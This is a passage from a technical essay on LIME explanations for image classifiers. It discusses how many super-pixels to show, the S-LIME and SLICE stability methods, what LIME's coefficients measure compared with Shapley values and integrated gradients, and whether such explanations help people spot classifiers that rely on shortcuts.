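A user can fit the model for K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and plot R² against K. If the curve rises steeply for three regions and then flattens, the fourth adds little to the surrogate's accuracy. If the curve rises slowly, the evidence is spread over many regions. Suppose a dog covers 16 regions with equal coefficients and nothing else in the image matters. Any five of them account for only 5/16 of what the full model explains, and a picture of those five wrongly suggests that the classifier relied on only those regions.

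R² on the masked images used for the fit never falls when K rises, even if the new region is irrelevant. A common correction is adjusted R²,

1 − (1 − R²) · (n − 1)/(n − K − 1)

which charges for each extra coefficient. With 100 masked images, an R² of 0.50 becomes 0.47 for K = 5 and 0.37 for K = 20. This doesn't charge enough if the program has picked the K best out of 60 candidates, because some of them will fit well by luck. Measuring R² on a few hundred new masked images is safer, though it requires more classifier runs.

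If the curve flattens well below 1, adding regions won't make the explanation adequate. In the three-region example, it levels off at 0.77 because the rest depends on a combination of regions. On a real image, the user might respond to a low limit by trying another segmentation that puts the whole face in one region, or by no longer relying on a linear explanation.

#### Whether the kept regions are enough

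Another approach is to hide everything except the K chosen regions, run the classifier again, and increase K until it returns the original class. This tests the regions on the classifier itself, but it can select a different set from R². In the three-region example, the best pair by R² is the collar and half of the face. A surrogate with these two regions has an R² of 0.55, but the pair scores only 0.4 when shown alone. The two halves of the face together score 0.6, but a surrogate with just those regions has an R² of 0.45.

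The number of super-pixels to keep also depends on the fill. For the Eskimo dog, Sokol and Flach report coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3 for the two strongest regions, which are adjacent. With the mean colour as the fill, adding the second region to the first raised the score only from 77% to 81%, although its coefficient suggests a gain of thirty points. By this test, K = 1 is enough. With black as the fill, the network predicted "Siberian husky" with 59% when only the first region was kept, so K = 1 is too small.

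It also helps to check whether the coefficients predict how the classifier's output changes when features are removed. A blog post in LIME's code repository, reproduced on uithub, does this for a text classifier that gives "atheism" a probability of 0.57. Two of the six words in the explanation have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both should lower the probability to 0.31, and according to the post the real probability is close to that. The same check on an image takes one classifier run per region. The surrogate in the three-region example fails it, because it predicts that hiding half of the face will lower the classifier's output by 0.25, and the actual drop is 0.5.

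#### Ties and readers

The cutoff K should also not separate regions with similar coefficients. If the sorted coefficients are 0.20, 0.12, 0.05, 0.012, 0.011 and 0.010, then K = 3 will give the same regions on almost every run, but with K = 5 the last two regions will vary by chance. A user can see this from the list of coefficients, but not from a picture that shows the top five regions in the same colour.

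There is little direct evidence on how to choose K for images. Guidotti and colleagues reported results for ten, twenty and thirty regions and found that lower-ranked regions lay inside the object less often, but this doesn't show whether the classifier used them. Other studies fix K or average over a few values. Ribeiro and colleagues rely on the plausible argument that people can take in five or ten regions but not fifty. However, they didn't measure how much people understood at different values of K.

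For an ordinary photograph with about 50 regions, it seems reasonable to start with five, look for a gap in the coefficients near that number, and report the R² of the regions shown. If five regions explain much less than the full model, the explanation should include this fact, because highlighting more regions may only make the picture harder to read.

### S-LIME: drawing masks until the choice repeats

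Zhou and colleagues try to make the selection repeatable with S-LIME, which checks each decision on the Lasso path. When a region is about to enter the model, S-LIME compares it with the runner-up. For each region, it computes c, the average product of the residual and the region's visibility, after rescaling the visibility so that all regions are comparable. The region with the larger c enters. If the two values are close, a new set of masks could easily reverse the order.

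The test estimates how much c₁ − c₂ would vary if LIME started again with new masks. If the gap is large enough for the same region to win with the required probability, S-LIME accepts it and moves on. Otherwise it increases the number of masked images from n to

n′ = n · (Z_required / Z_observed)²

where Z_observed is the gap divided by its expected variation between two runs, and Z_required is the value for the chosen confidence, such as 1.645 for 95%. If 1,000 masked images give a Z of 0.8, S-LIME needs about 4,200. It draws them and restarts the path from the beginning. Since two regions may be truly equal, the user also sets a maximum, after which S-LIME accepts whichever region is ahead. In the three-region example, asking for K = 2 would always use up this maximum, and the result would still be a coin toss.

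Zhou and colleagues compared S-LIME with LIME on tables of numbers and hospital records. They explained the same prediction 20 times and compared the sets of top features using the Jaccard index. These are the results for one tumour in a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which a random forest had classified:

| Features compared | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
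| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

LIME always found the same two leading features but often swapped their order, so agreement is poor for the top feature and perfect for the top two. The fifth feature varied even with S-LIME because two candidates had almost the same influence.

The difference was larger for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital data. With 25 measurements per hour, there are 600 candidate features, as many as a very fine segmentation of an image would give. For two patients, LIME's agreement was between 0.17 and 0.37, and S-LIME's was between 0.78 and 1.

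S-LIME had far more data than LIME in these comparisons. LIME used 1,000 altered inputs each time, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patients. Running ordinary LIME with as many inputs would probably have closed much of the gap. S-LIME adds a way to decide when to stop, which avoids running the classifier 100,000 times on a case that needs fewer runs.

With 60 regions and a typical gap of 0.1 between the scores and the best linear model, the formula gives a minimum of 17,000 masked images to separate coefficients of 0.030 and 0.025 with 95% confidence. The minimum is even higher early on the path, when the residuals still contain the effects of regions that haven't entered. Processing that many images would often be a poor use of computing time, because it hardly matters to a reader looking at a highlighted picture which of two such similar regions comes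 fourth.

S-LIME also tests only the top two candidates at each step. Zhou and colleagues describe a stricter version that compares the top candidate with all the others, but they didn't use it because it was slower and they saw no loss of performance without it. This shortcut is less obviously safe for images, because with dozens of small super-pixels, the third and fourth candidates may be almost as close to the top one as the second is.

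None of S-LIME's experiments uses images, so its measurements are good evidence that more samples stabilise a Lasso selection, but they don't show how many masked images a photograph needs. According to *slime*, a page for a modified copy of the code, students on a master's course at the University of Amsterdam extended the code to images, and the original project adopted their work. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, and a perfectly repeatable selection wouldn't change that.

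### SLICE: removing regions that change sign

*SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for images, motivated by a serious disagreement between LIME runs in which a region can count as evidence for the class in one run and against it in the next. In the paper's example, InceptionV3 gives "Egyptian cat" a probability of 0.45, and some of the five most positive regions in one LIME run are among the five most negative in another.

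SLICE has no fixed K. It draws 10,000 random resamples, with repeats allowed, from the masked images it has already scored, and fits a ridge regression to each. This technique, called the bootstrap, imitates running LIME 10,000 times without running the classifier again. If a super-pixel's coefficient is positive in some fits and negative in others, SLICE removes that super-pixel and repeats the procedure with the rest, for up to ten rounds.

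The paper's text and pseudocode differ on what happens to the removed regions. In the text, SLICE stops hiding them, which would require new masked images. In the pseudocode, it only deletes them from the regression, so they are still hidden in some images, which adds unexplained variation to the scores.

This filter is strict, because a coefficient must be about four times as large as its typical error to have the same sign in all 10,000 resamples. With 60 regions, 1,000 masked images and the same gap of 0.1 as before, the error is about 0.0065, so only regions with coefficients above roughly 0.025 would be kept. With 4,000 masked images, the limit would drop to about 0.013 and more regions would be kept. The number of regions in the explanation therefore depends on how precisely their coefficients are estimated as well as on the classifier. This is more sensible than always showing five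 regions, provided that readers don't assume a missing region is irrelevant.

SLICE also replaces the fill with a blur. It tries several blur strengths and chooses the one that gives the linear model the highest adjusted R². Since the numbers of masks and regions are the same for every strength, choosing by ordinary R² would give the same result.

#### Where the consistency comes from

The tests used 50 pictures of pets and 50 from Pascal VOC, with InceptionV3 and ResNet-50 and 20 runs per method. Bora and colleagues' consistency score goes from 0 to 1 and multiplies two parts, one for stable signs and one for stable ranks. They also tested the blur and the removal of regions separately. The supplement to *SLICE* (2024) gives the median advantage of the complete method:

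| Images and network | Over LIME | Over blur alone | Over removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, InceptionV3 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Pets, ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Pascal VOC, InceptionV3 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Most of the gain comes from the blur. On ResNet-50, removing unstable super-pixels as well adds almost nothing. SLICE is therefore weak evidence that better selection makes explanations consistent, although Bora and colleagues present selection first.

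The blur helps so much because it changes the image very little. The paper's example compares blurs with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 pixel, and mixes each pixel only with others up to two pixels away. A person would easily recognise the image even at the strongest setting, and at the weakest it hardly changes at all. For such small changes, the classifier's score usually changes almost in proportion, so a linear model fits well and leaves little error to disturb the coefficients. Choosing the blur strength by R² favours these small changes. But as with Kleinlein and colleagues' mild blur, the coefficients then don't describe the effect of removing a region.

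The comparison also put LIME at a disadvantage, because Bora and colleagues used a version that fills hidden regions with black, which makes the scores vary much more than the default mean colour does.

The consistency score has two weaknesses. First, the score is higher when signs are stable, and SLICE removes the regions whose signs are unstable, so some of the improvement follows from the design. Second, the score compares ranks using rank-biased overlap with its parameter set to 0.2. With this setting, 80% of the overlap value depends on whether two runs put the same region first, and another 16% on how far their top two agree. The third, fourth and fifth regions hardly affect the value, although they are usually the ones that change between runs.

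#### Whether the explanations are more accurate

Bora and colleagues also report that SLICE has better fidelity than LIME, using variants of the insertion and deletion tests. SLICE did better on most images, and the differences are statistically significant for every combination of dataset and network, but they are very small. In the variant that averages the change in the score, SLICE's median advantage was between 0.001 and 0.01, on a scale where the class probability goes from 0 to 1.

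This variant removes regions with the same kind of blur that SLICE uses to make its explanations, while LIME makes its explanations by blacking regions out. That mismatch may explain why, on the pet pictures with InceptionV3, Bora and colleagues estimate a 41% chance that blurring regions in LIME's order would raise the average score instead of lowering it. An explanation can correctly identify the regions that matter when they are blacked out and still be useless for predicting the effect of a faint blur.

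SLICE took 89 seconds per image on InceptionV3, where LIME took 19, and 45 seconds on ResNet-50, where LIME took 12. In the time SLICE takes, a LIME user could run about four times as many masked images, which would halve the random error of each coefficient without changing how masked super-pixels are filled in.

*Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* (Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the experiments independently on the same two image collections and added a third, MS COCO. It confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME but disputed its advantage in fidelity, because LIME's highlighted regions often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects. This weakens the claim that SLICE's explanations are more accurate, though it doesn't prove that LIME's are.

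Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also propose a version of LIME that uses a regular grid, and report that it improves stability while remaining efficient. Telnoff and colleagues likewise got stable rankings from a 4×4 grid. Fewer, larger regions are therefore worth trying before a more elaborate selection method. With larger regions, a K of five also leaves out less of the image.

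## What the coefficients measure

Even if repeated runs agree on a coefficient, its meaning isn't obvious. If a super-pixel has a coefficient of 0.1, hiding it in the original image might lower the score by 0.1, by 0.8 or not at all. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out which values LIME's coefficients approach as the number of masked images grows, with complete solutions for two simple kinds of classifier. It is easy to see how these classifiers work, so they are a good test of what the coefficients measure.

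### The limit with many masked images

The analysis follows the default software, with coin-toss masks and a linear model over all the regions, but leaves out the small ridge penalty. For a given image, segmentation and fill, each coefficient settles on a fixed value. The formula for this value is long at most bandwidths. When the bandwidth is very large, all masks count equally, and it shrinks to

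βⱼ = 2 · ( E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f] )

where E[f] is the average score over all masks and E[f | zⱼ = 1] is the average over the masks that show region j. If these averages are 0.25 and 0.35, the coefficient is 0.20. The factor of 2 is there because each region is visible in half of the masks. The overall average therefore lies midway between the average with the region visible (0.35) and the average with it hidden (0.15), and doubling the gap gives the difference between those two. Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value.

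The short formula is also a good approximation at the default bandwidth of 0.25. This bandwidth isn't large, but with about 60 regions, nearly all coin-toss masks get similar weights. The formula also explains why Pihlgren and Främling found almost no difference between LIME and RISE with thousands of random masks. RISE gives each region the value E[f | zⱼ = 1], which ranks the regions in the same order as LIME's limit.

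Garreau and Mardaoui also show that the limit is linear in f, so if a score is the sum of two other scores, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. This lets a user compare two classes by subtraction. In the guitar picture, subtracting the coefficients for "acoustic guitar" from those for "electric guitar" would explain the difference between the two scores, and a fretboard that raised both equally would cancel out. Linearity also means that a region's coefficients over all 1,000 ImageNet classes add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. A region with a positive coefficient for one class must therefore have a negative coefficient for at least one other. These properties don't hold for K-Lasso, which may choose different regions for each class.

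The paper proves a bound on how many masked images are enough to get close to the limit. The bound grows as d⁷ · e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of regions and ν is the bandwidth. For 60 regions, the default bandwidth and a probability as the score, the full version in the appendix gives about 3 × 10⁴⁹ masked images as enough to bring the combined error of all the coefficients below 0.1 with 95% probability. Even with an unlimited bandwidth, the figure is 5 × 10²¹.

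These numbers are useless as a guide to practice, because the bound is a sufficient number of masked images and far fewer will do. One reason it is so high is that the proof allows for every mask having the lowest possible weight, e⁻⁸, which only a completely hidden image gets. If the scores typically differ from the best linear model by 0.1, the ordinary regression formula gives a combined error of about 0.05 with 1,000 masked images. Garreau and Mardaoui call their control over the error quite poor when there are many regions or the bandwidth is small, but their experiments with 1,000 masked images match the predicted limits well.

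### A classifier that adds up pixels

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For such a classifier, the coefficient of a super-pixel is

βⱼ = Σᵤ wᵤ · (xᵤ − rᵤ)

where the sum runs over the pixels u in the region, wᵤ is the classifier's weight for the pixel, xᵤ its value in the image and rᵤ its value in the fill. This is exactly how much the score drops when the region is hidden, whatever else is visible. The bandwidth makes no difference.

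Suppose a region has three pixels with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and weights 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. With a black fill, where every rᵤ is 0, the coefficient is 0.18 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.19. With the region's mean of 0.6 as the fill, it is 0.06 − 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.07. Both values are correct because they measure the effects of different replacements.

If all three weights were 0.1, the coefficient would be 0.18 with black and exactly zero with the mean. Filling with the mean gives zero for any region in which the weights are equal, because replacing pixels with their mean doesn't change their sum. A classifier that measured the brightness of the sky would therefore get a coefficient of zero for every patch of sky, however uneven the clouds. The earlier experiments on fills found that the mean colour hides too little in nearly uniform regions. It also fails in varied regions when the classifier weights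 their pixels equally.

A black fill also misses the influence of super-pixels that are already black. Garreau and Mardaoui took a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and built a linear classifier with its highest weights in the lower right corner. The super-pixel in that corner was entirely black, so blacking it out changed nothing and its coefficient was zero. The five LIME runs matched the formula. For the same reason, a black fill can't reveal that a classifier relies on a dark area, such as the air in a lung on an X-ray.

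### A classifier that needs several regions at once

The paper's other solved case is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, hiding any super-pixel that contains part of the shape makes the detector return 0.

If the whole shape lies within one super-pixel, that super-pixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, which is what anyone would want. If the shape extends over p super-pixels, each of them gets about

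1 / 2^(p−1)

and the rest get zero. The reason is that showing one of these super-pixels changes the score only if the other p − 1 are already visible, and with coin-toss masks that happens with a probability of 1/2^(p−1). For two regions the coefficient is 0.5, and for four it is 0.125. (These are the values for a large bandwidth. With 60 regions and the default bandwidth, the coefficient for four rises to about 0.14.) In the original image, hiding any one of the four would still lower the score from 1 to 0.

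A region's coefficient does not depend on how much of the shape the region contains. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the coefficient is halved even if only a very small part of the shape crosses into a second super-pixel. A super-pixel containing one pixel of the shape can thus get the same coefficient as the one containing the rest. A missing pixel usually changes a real network's output very little, so the effect should be milder there, but it is another reason not to read a coefficient as the share of a feature that a region contains.

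The fill can distort this case too. If a super-pixel's mean colour is brighter than the threshold, hiding it doesn't switch the detector off, so its coefficient is zero even though the shape runs through it. If an otherwise bright super-pixel contains a dark pixel that must be bright for the detector to fire, filling with the mean colour makes that pixel bright. Hiding the super-pixel then helps to create the shape, so its coefficient is negative by the general formula in the appendix.

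### How Shapley values divide the credit

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but replaces the locality weights. A mask that shows v of the d regions gets the weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, v) · v · (d − v) )

where C(d, v) is the number of masks that show exactly v regions. With four regions, masks that show one or three of them get a weight of 0.25 and masks that show two get 0.125. The formula divides by zero for the original image and for the image with everything hidden. Their weights are infinite, which means that the surrogate must reproduce these two scores exactly. As a result, the coefficients always add up to the difference between them.

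The weighting favours masks that hide or show very few regions. With 60 regions, about a fifth of the remaining weight goes to masks that hide or show exactly one region, which coin tosses almost never produce.

If Kernel SHAP scores every possible mask, its coefficients are the Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is defined by a process in which all regions start hidden and are revealed one at a time. It is the change in the score when that region appears, averaged over all possible orders. For the shape detector, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the p necessary regions appears. Each of these regions is last in 1/p of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/p.

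The table compares the two. The last column gives the R² of LIME's surrogate when it is fitted to unlimited masked images with equal weights, which equals p/(2^p − 1).

| Regions needed | LIME, each | LIME, total | Shapley, each | R² of LIME's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.03 |

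The methods agree when the shape spans up to two regions, but their results diverge quickly when it spans more. With eight regions, only about four of LIME's 1,000 default masks will show the whole shape, so the coefficients depend on those four scores and are barely distinguishable from random error.

This can change the ranking. Suppose a ship's hull covers four super-pixels and adds 0.6 to the score when all four are visible, while a flag in a single super-pixel adds 0.1. LIME gives each part of the hull 0.6/8 = 0.075 and the flag 0.10, so the flag comes first. The Shapley values are 0.15 for each part of the hull and 0.10 for the flag. Someone who tried to recover the hull's contribution by adding its four coefficients would get 0.3 from LIME and the correct 0.6 from Shapley values. If the segmentation cut the hull into eight pieces, LIME's total would drop below 0.04. (Each piece's Shapley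 value would be 0.075, which puts the flag first there as well, but the total would still be 0.6.)

Kernel SHAP is better for someone who wants numbers that add up. But neither method measures the effect of removing one region from the original image, which is a drop of 0.6 for any part of the hull. Nor can either method distinguish a classifier that needs every region from one that needs only one of them, as with the dog's two ears. If any one of four regions is enough for a score of 1, showing a region changes the score only when the other three are hidden. This is just as likely as all three being visible, which is when a region matters to a classifier that needs all four. LIME therefore again gives each region 0.125, and the Shapley value is again 0.25.

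There is also little evidence that the Shapley weights improve the ranking on real networks. In Pihlgren and Främling's test with thousands of random masks, the Shapley weights did slightly worse than equal weights.

### The link to integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an explanation method that uses the network's internals to compute gradients. The gradient at a pixel measures how fast the score changes when that pixel's value changes slightly. When the score is near its maximum, a small change may have no effect, so the gradient at the original image can be close to zero even for important pixels. Integrated gradients therefore fades the whole image gradually into a reference image, computes the gradient at several steps and averages it. The method then assigns each pixel its average gradient multiplied by the difference between its values in the original and reference images.

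The formula for the linear classifier suggests that the coefficient of a super-pixel should be roughly the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels, if the averaged gradients are treated as the weights of a linear classifier and LIME's fill as the reference image. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on seven networks, with 1,000 images for each. Four networks classified 32 by 32 pixel pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and three classified ImageNet photographs. The researchers computed the integrated gradients with 20 steps and used the Jaccard index to compare the regions with the largest positive values.

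| Network | Layers | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An index of 0.35 means that the two methods share about 2.6 of their top five regions. The ImageNet photographs have 60 regions on average, and two random sets of five out of 60 would share about 0.4 regions, which gives an index of about 0.05. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the regions usually lie close together even when they differ, though the sizes of the coefficients don't match.

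The overlap is impressive for such a crude approximation, but the drop from 0.99 to 0.35 overstates the effect of network depth. The CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that, if quickshift produces one region per window, the paper's settings would divide a featureless picture into only about 20 regions. Chance agreement on the top five would then be about 0.15. The network with near-perfect agreement also classified only 35% of the pictures correctly, so its explanations were of little use. Within CIFAR-10, where the comparison is fairer, agreement still falls as layers are added.

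Interactions between regions are a likely cause of the differences between the methods. In a smooth version of the shape detector, the score is the product of the visibilities of the p regions, where 0.5 means that a region has faded halfway into the fill. When all the regions fade together and their visibility is t, the gradient for one region is t^(p−1), which averages 1/p over t from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same result as the Shapley value here, while LIME still gives 1/2^(p−1). All three methods give the same numbers for a classifier that only adds up contributions, so the more a network combines regions, the more the methods can differ.

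Where the approximation works, it needs 20 gradients instead of 1,000 classifier runs, but the user must have access to the network. It also fails for some classifiers that LIME can handle. A random forest's score changes in jumps and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero between jumps and integrated gradients gives every input an attribution of zero. A close match between the two methods doesn't show that either explanation is good, and the paper didn't evaluate the quality of the integrated gradients.

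### What a sum of regions cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated one limit with a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". We can work out from the solved cases what LIME would show for this classifier, which depends on details the user can't see.

Suppose the "retro" classifier is linear with equal weights everywhere, so its score rises in proportion to the average tint of all the pixels. The default mean-colour fill does not change the average tint, so every coefficient is zero. With a grey fill, each region's coefficient is proportional to its area and how strongly it is tinted, and LIME highlights five big brownish regions. A user would probably look for something old-fashioned in them, such as a hat or a carriage. Now suppose the classifier requires the entire picture to be tinted. With 60 regions and a grey fill, each coefficient is 1/2⁵⁹, and apart from the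 original image, LIME is unlikely to draw any mask that scores above zero.

The same difficulty arises with sharpness, contrast and the arrangement of objects. A photograph may count as a "portrait" because one face fills the frame, which is a property of the whole image, not of any one region.

Strong interactions between regions are the other limit, and they can make an important region disappear from the explanation. Consider a classifier that returns 1 if the left and right halves of an image match and 0 otherwise. With each half as one region and black as the fill, the halves match when both are visible or both are hidden. The average score is 0.5 whether the left half is visible or hidden, and the same is true of the right half. Both coefficients and both Shapley values are therefore zero, even though hiding either half of the original image lowers the score from 1 to 0.

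Few real networks are this extreme, and a low R² is some warning of missing interactions. R² would be exactly 0 for the matching halves and 0.27 for a detector that needs four regions. But a low R² doesn't identify which combination is missing. It could come from one strong interaction that a better segmentation would fix, or from hundreds of weak ones.

### Trees

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested also using the measured fidelity to choose between several kinds of surrogate, but left this to future work. LIMEtree, Sokol and Flach's regression tree, is one alternative to the linear model. One tree covers several classes, so each leaf of the tree gives a score for every class. Sokol and Flach designed the method mainly to avoid the competing or contradictory evidence that separate explanations for each class can present. For a photograph that might show a husky or a wolf, the reader could follow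 a single branch and see how hiding the snow changes both scores.

A tree works very well in cases where a linear model fails. For a detector that needs four regions, the tree checks them one at a time and predicts 0 as soon as one is hidden, so it reproduces the classifier perfectly with five leaves. For the matching halves, it needs four leaves.

A decision tree is much worse at representing plain addition. If ten regions each add a different amount to the score, a linear surrogate needs ten coefficients and an intercept, while a tree may need a separate leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations of regions. In general, a tree that reproduces every score for d regions can need up to 2^d leaves. That is 2,048 for the 11 regions of the Eskimo dog photograph, which a computer can handle easily but no reader would work through, and about 10¹⁸ for 60 regions.

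In their title, Sokol and Flach call LIMEtree's explanations faithful. A tree that is allowed to grow is almost guaranteed to reach high fidelity on the masked images, since a large enough tree can memorise all their scores. Users need to know how faithful a tree is when it is still small enough to read.

### Adding pairs to the linear model

A smaller change is to add terms to the linear model for pairs of regions, such as β₁₂·z₁·z₂, which is nonzero only when regions 1 and 2 are both visible. In the three-region example, where the classifier recognised a dog's face only if both halves were visible, one such term would raise R² from 0.77 to 1. For a detector that needs four regions, adding all the pairs among them raises R² from 0.27 to 0.67, and the remaining variance depends on groups of three and four regions.

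The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of regions. Sixteen regions have 120 pairs, so the model has 137 unknowns, including the single regions and the intercept. LIME can estimate these reasonably well from 1,000 masked images. Sixty regions have 1,770 pairs, which gives the model more unknowns than scores.

A user could add terms only for pairs of the ten regions with the largest coefficients. This adds just 45 terms and needs no further classifier runs. It works for the dog's face, because each half has a sizeable coefficient, but it would miss the matching halves, whose individual coefficients are zero.

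For regions that LIME has already highlighted, it is simpler to test the interaction directly. The user hides region 1, then region 2, then both, and computes

f(original) − f(1 hidden) − f(2 hidden) + f(both hidden)

The result is zero if the two regions' contributions are additive. It is positive if the classifier needs both regions and negative if either is enough, two behaviours that LIME's coefficients and Shapley values do not distinguish. Checking all ten pairs among five highlighted regions takes only 15 classifier runs in addition to the original. The test uses the same fill as the explanation, so if black patches disturb the classifier, they will affect these scores as well.

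## Whether the explanations expose faulty classifiers

A classifier that has learned to rely on a shortcut, such as a watermark or a typical background, can do well on its test images and still fail elsewhere. Finding such faults is one of the main reasons to explain predictions. The best-known evidence that LIME can find them is the 2016 paper's experiment with wolves and huskies.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

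Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

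They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the questions again after seeing the same photographs with explanations. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

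| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The paper gives only these totals, not how each student's answers changed, but the rise in the second row is very unlikely to be luck. Even if the two students who left out snow afterwards had both mentioned it before, 15 students would have changed in one direction and 2 in the other. Seventeen coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about once in 400 tries. The fall in trust could more easily be luck. The probability of getting a split at least as uneven by chance is between about 2% and 9%, depending on how many students changed their minds each way.

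The explanations may not have caused all of the change. The same students answered before and after seeing them, and there was no control group that answered twice without explanations or with meaningless ones. Asking people the same question twice suggests to them that they missed something the first time. The photographs also gave a strong hint, since both mistakes involved snow, and 12 students had noticed this before seeing the explanations. However, all of the students also had other guesses at that point, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that they were much more certain about the snow afterwards.

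The experiment also did not include a sound classifier. If the students had seen explanations of a good classifier with one patch of snow highlighted, some might have lost trust in it too. Explanations that made people distrust every classifier would therefore have done very well in this test.

Ribeiro and colleagues knew the classifier's fault and chose photographs that showed it. An ordinary user has thousands of images and doesn't know which to look at. If a watermark appears in 2% of them, a random sample of ten will include at least one watermarked image only about 18% of the time. For text, the 2016 paper describes a method for choosing a varied set of documents whose explanations together cover the most important words. It leaves the problem unsolved for images, because a super-pixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

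### The stronger results are from text

The test in which LIME found over 90% of a classifier's words used book and DVD reviews, not images.

The larger experiments with people also used text. In one, crowd workers chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first had higher test accuracy, 94.0% against 88.6%, but did worse on a new collection of websites, 57.3% against 69.0%, because the newsgroup posts contained headers and author names that don't carry over to other texts. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. They were good at picking the classifier that did better on the websites, and they were better at it when LIME chose the words in the explanations than when a simpler method did.

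This is a fairer test than the wolf experiment, since people could choose wrongly and LIME was compared with another method. But the results may not carry over to images. If an explanation highlights the word "Posting", the reader knows exactly what the classifier used, but a highlighted patch of snow could mean that it used whiteness, brightness, a smooth texture or the edge of a paw.

### Matching, noticing and deciding

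A classifier's fault can go undetected or uncorrected for three reasons. The explanation may not match the classifier, for example because the fill used to hide super-pixels leaves white snow white. If it matches, the user may see nothing odd about the highlighted snow. A user who notices the fault may still make the same decision as before, or a worse one.

Success at one of these three points doesn't guarantee success at the next, so it matters which one a study measured. Insertion and deletion scores measure only the match between the explanation and the classifier. The people who ranked DSEG-LIME's pictures expressed a preference, which is not one of the three. The wolf experiment measured whether people noticed the fault, and its question about trust comes close to measuring a decision, although nobody had to act on the answer.

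### Whether the explanation matches a known fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image classifiers and compared 15 explanation methods, including LIME with 50 super-pixels and 1,000 masked images. For one fault, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network told skies from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal.

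They compared the explanations of 190 such images with an ideal map that gives all the importance to the background and none to the animal. They measured visual similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59, and the best method, integrated gradients, scored 0.70.

LIME pointed to the background, but only moderately well. Part of the gap may not come from errors in LIME. The 97% shows that the background is enough for this network, but not that the network ignores the animal. If the network uses both, a faithful explanation would highlight both and score lower.

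LIME scored 0.88 on a second reference, one of the highest scores. This reference weights the ideal map by the method's own explanation of the empty background, so it mostly measures how well a method's explanations agree with each other. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added, scored 0.98 on this reference but 0.075 on the ideal map. LIME's 0.59 on the ideal map is therefore a better guide than its 0.88.

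Other faults barely changed the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of the training images mislabelled, then compared its explanations for those images with the explanations from a network trained on the right labels. For every method, the two explanations looked alike, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. This makes sense for LIME, because a network that has learned to call a certain dog a bird may still be responding to the dog, so LIME would highlight the same regions for the wrong label as for the right one.

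They also generated explanations for pictures of clothing from networks trained for other tasks, such as reading digits. LIME's maps still looked somewhat like those for the right network (similarity 0.46 to 0.72), but the order of importance was almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.01 to 0.18). Someone comparing the maps by eye could miss that the wrong network was running.

### Whether people notice

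The same paper includes a study with 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning. Adebayo and colleagues used three gradient methods in the study and left out LIME, partly because they regard it as an approximation of the gradient. The approximation is rough at best with LIME's default masks, which hide half of the picture.

The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. One network had learned each breed with its own background, such as pugs on a highway. These are the median ratings:

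| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
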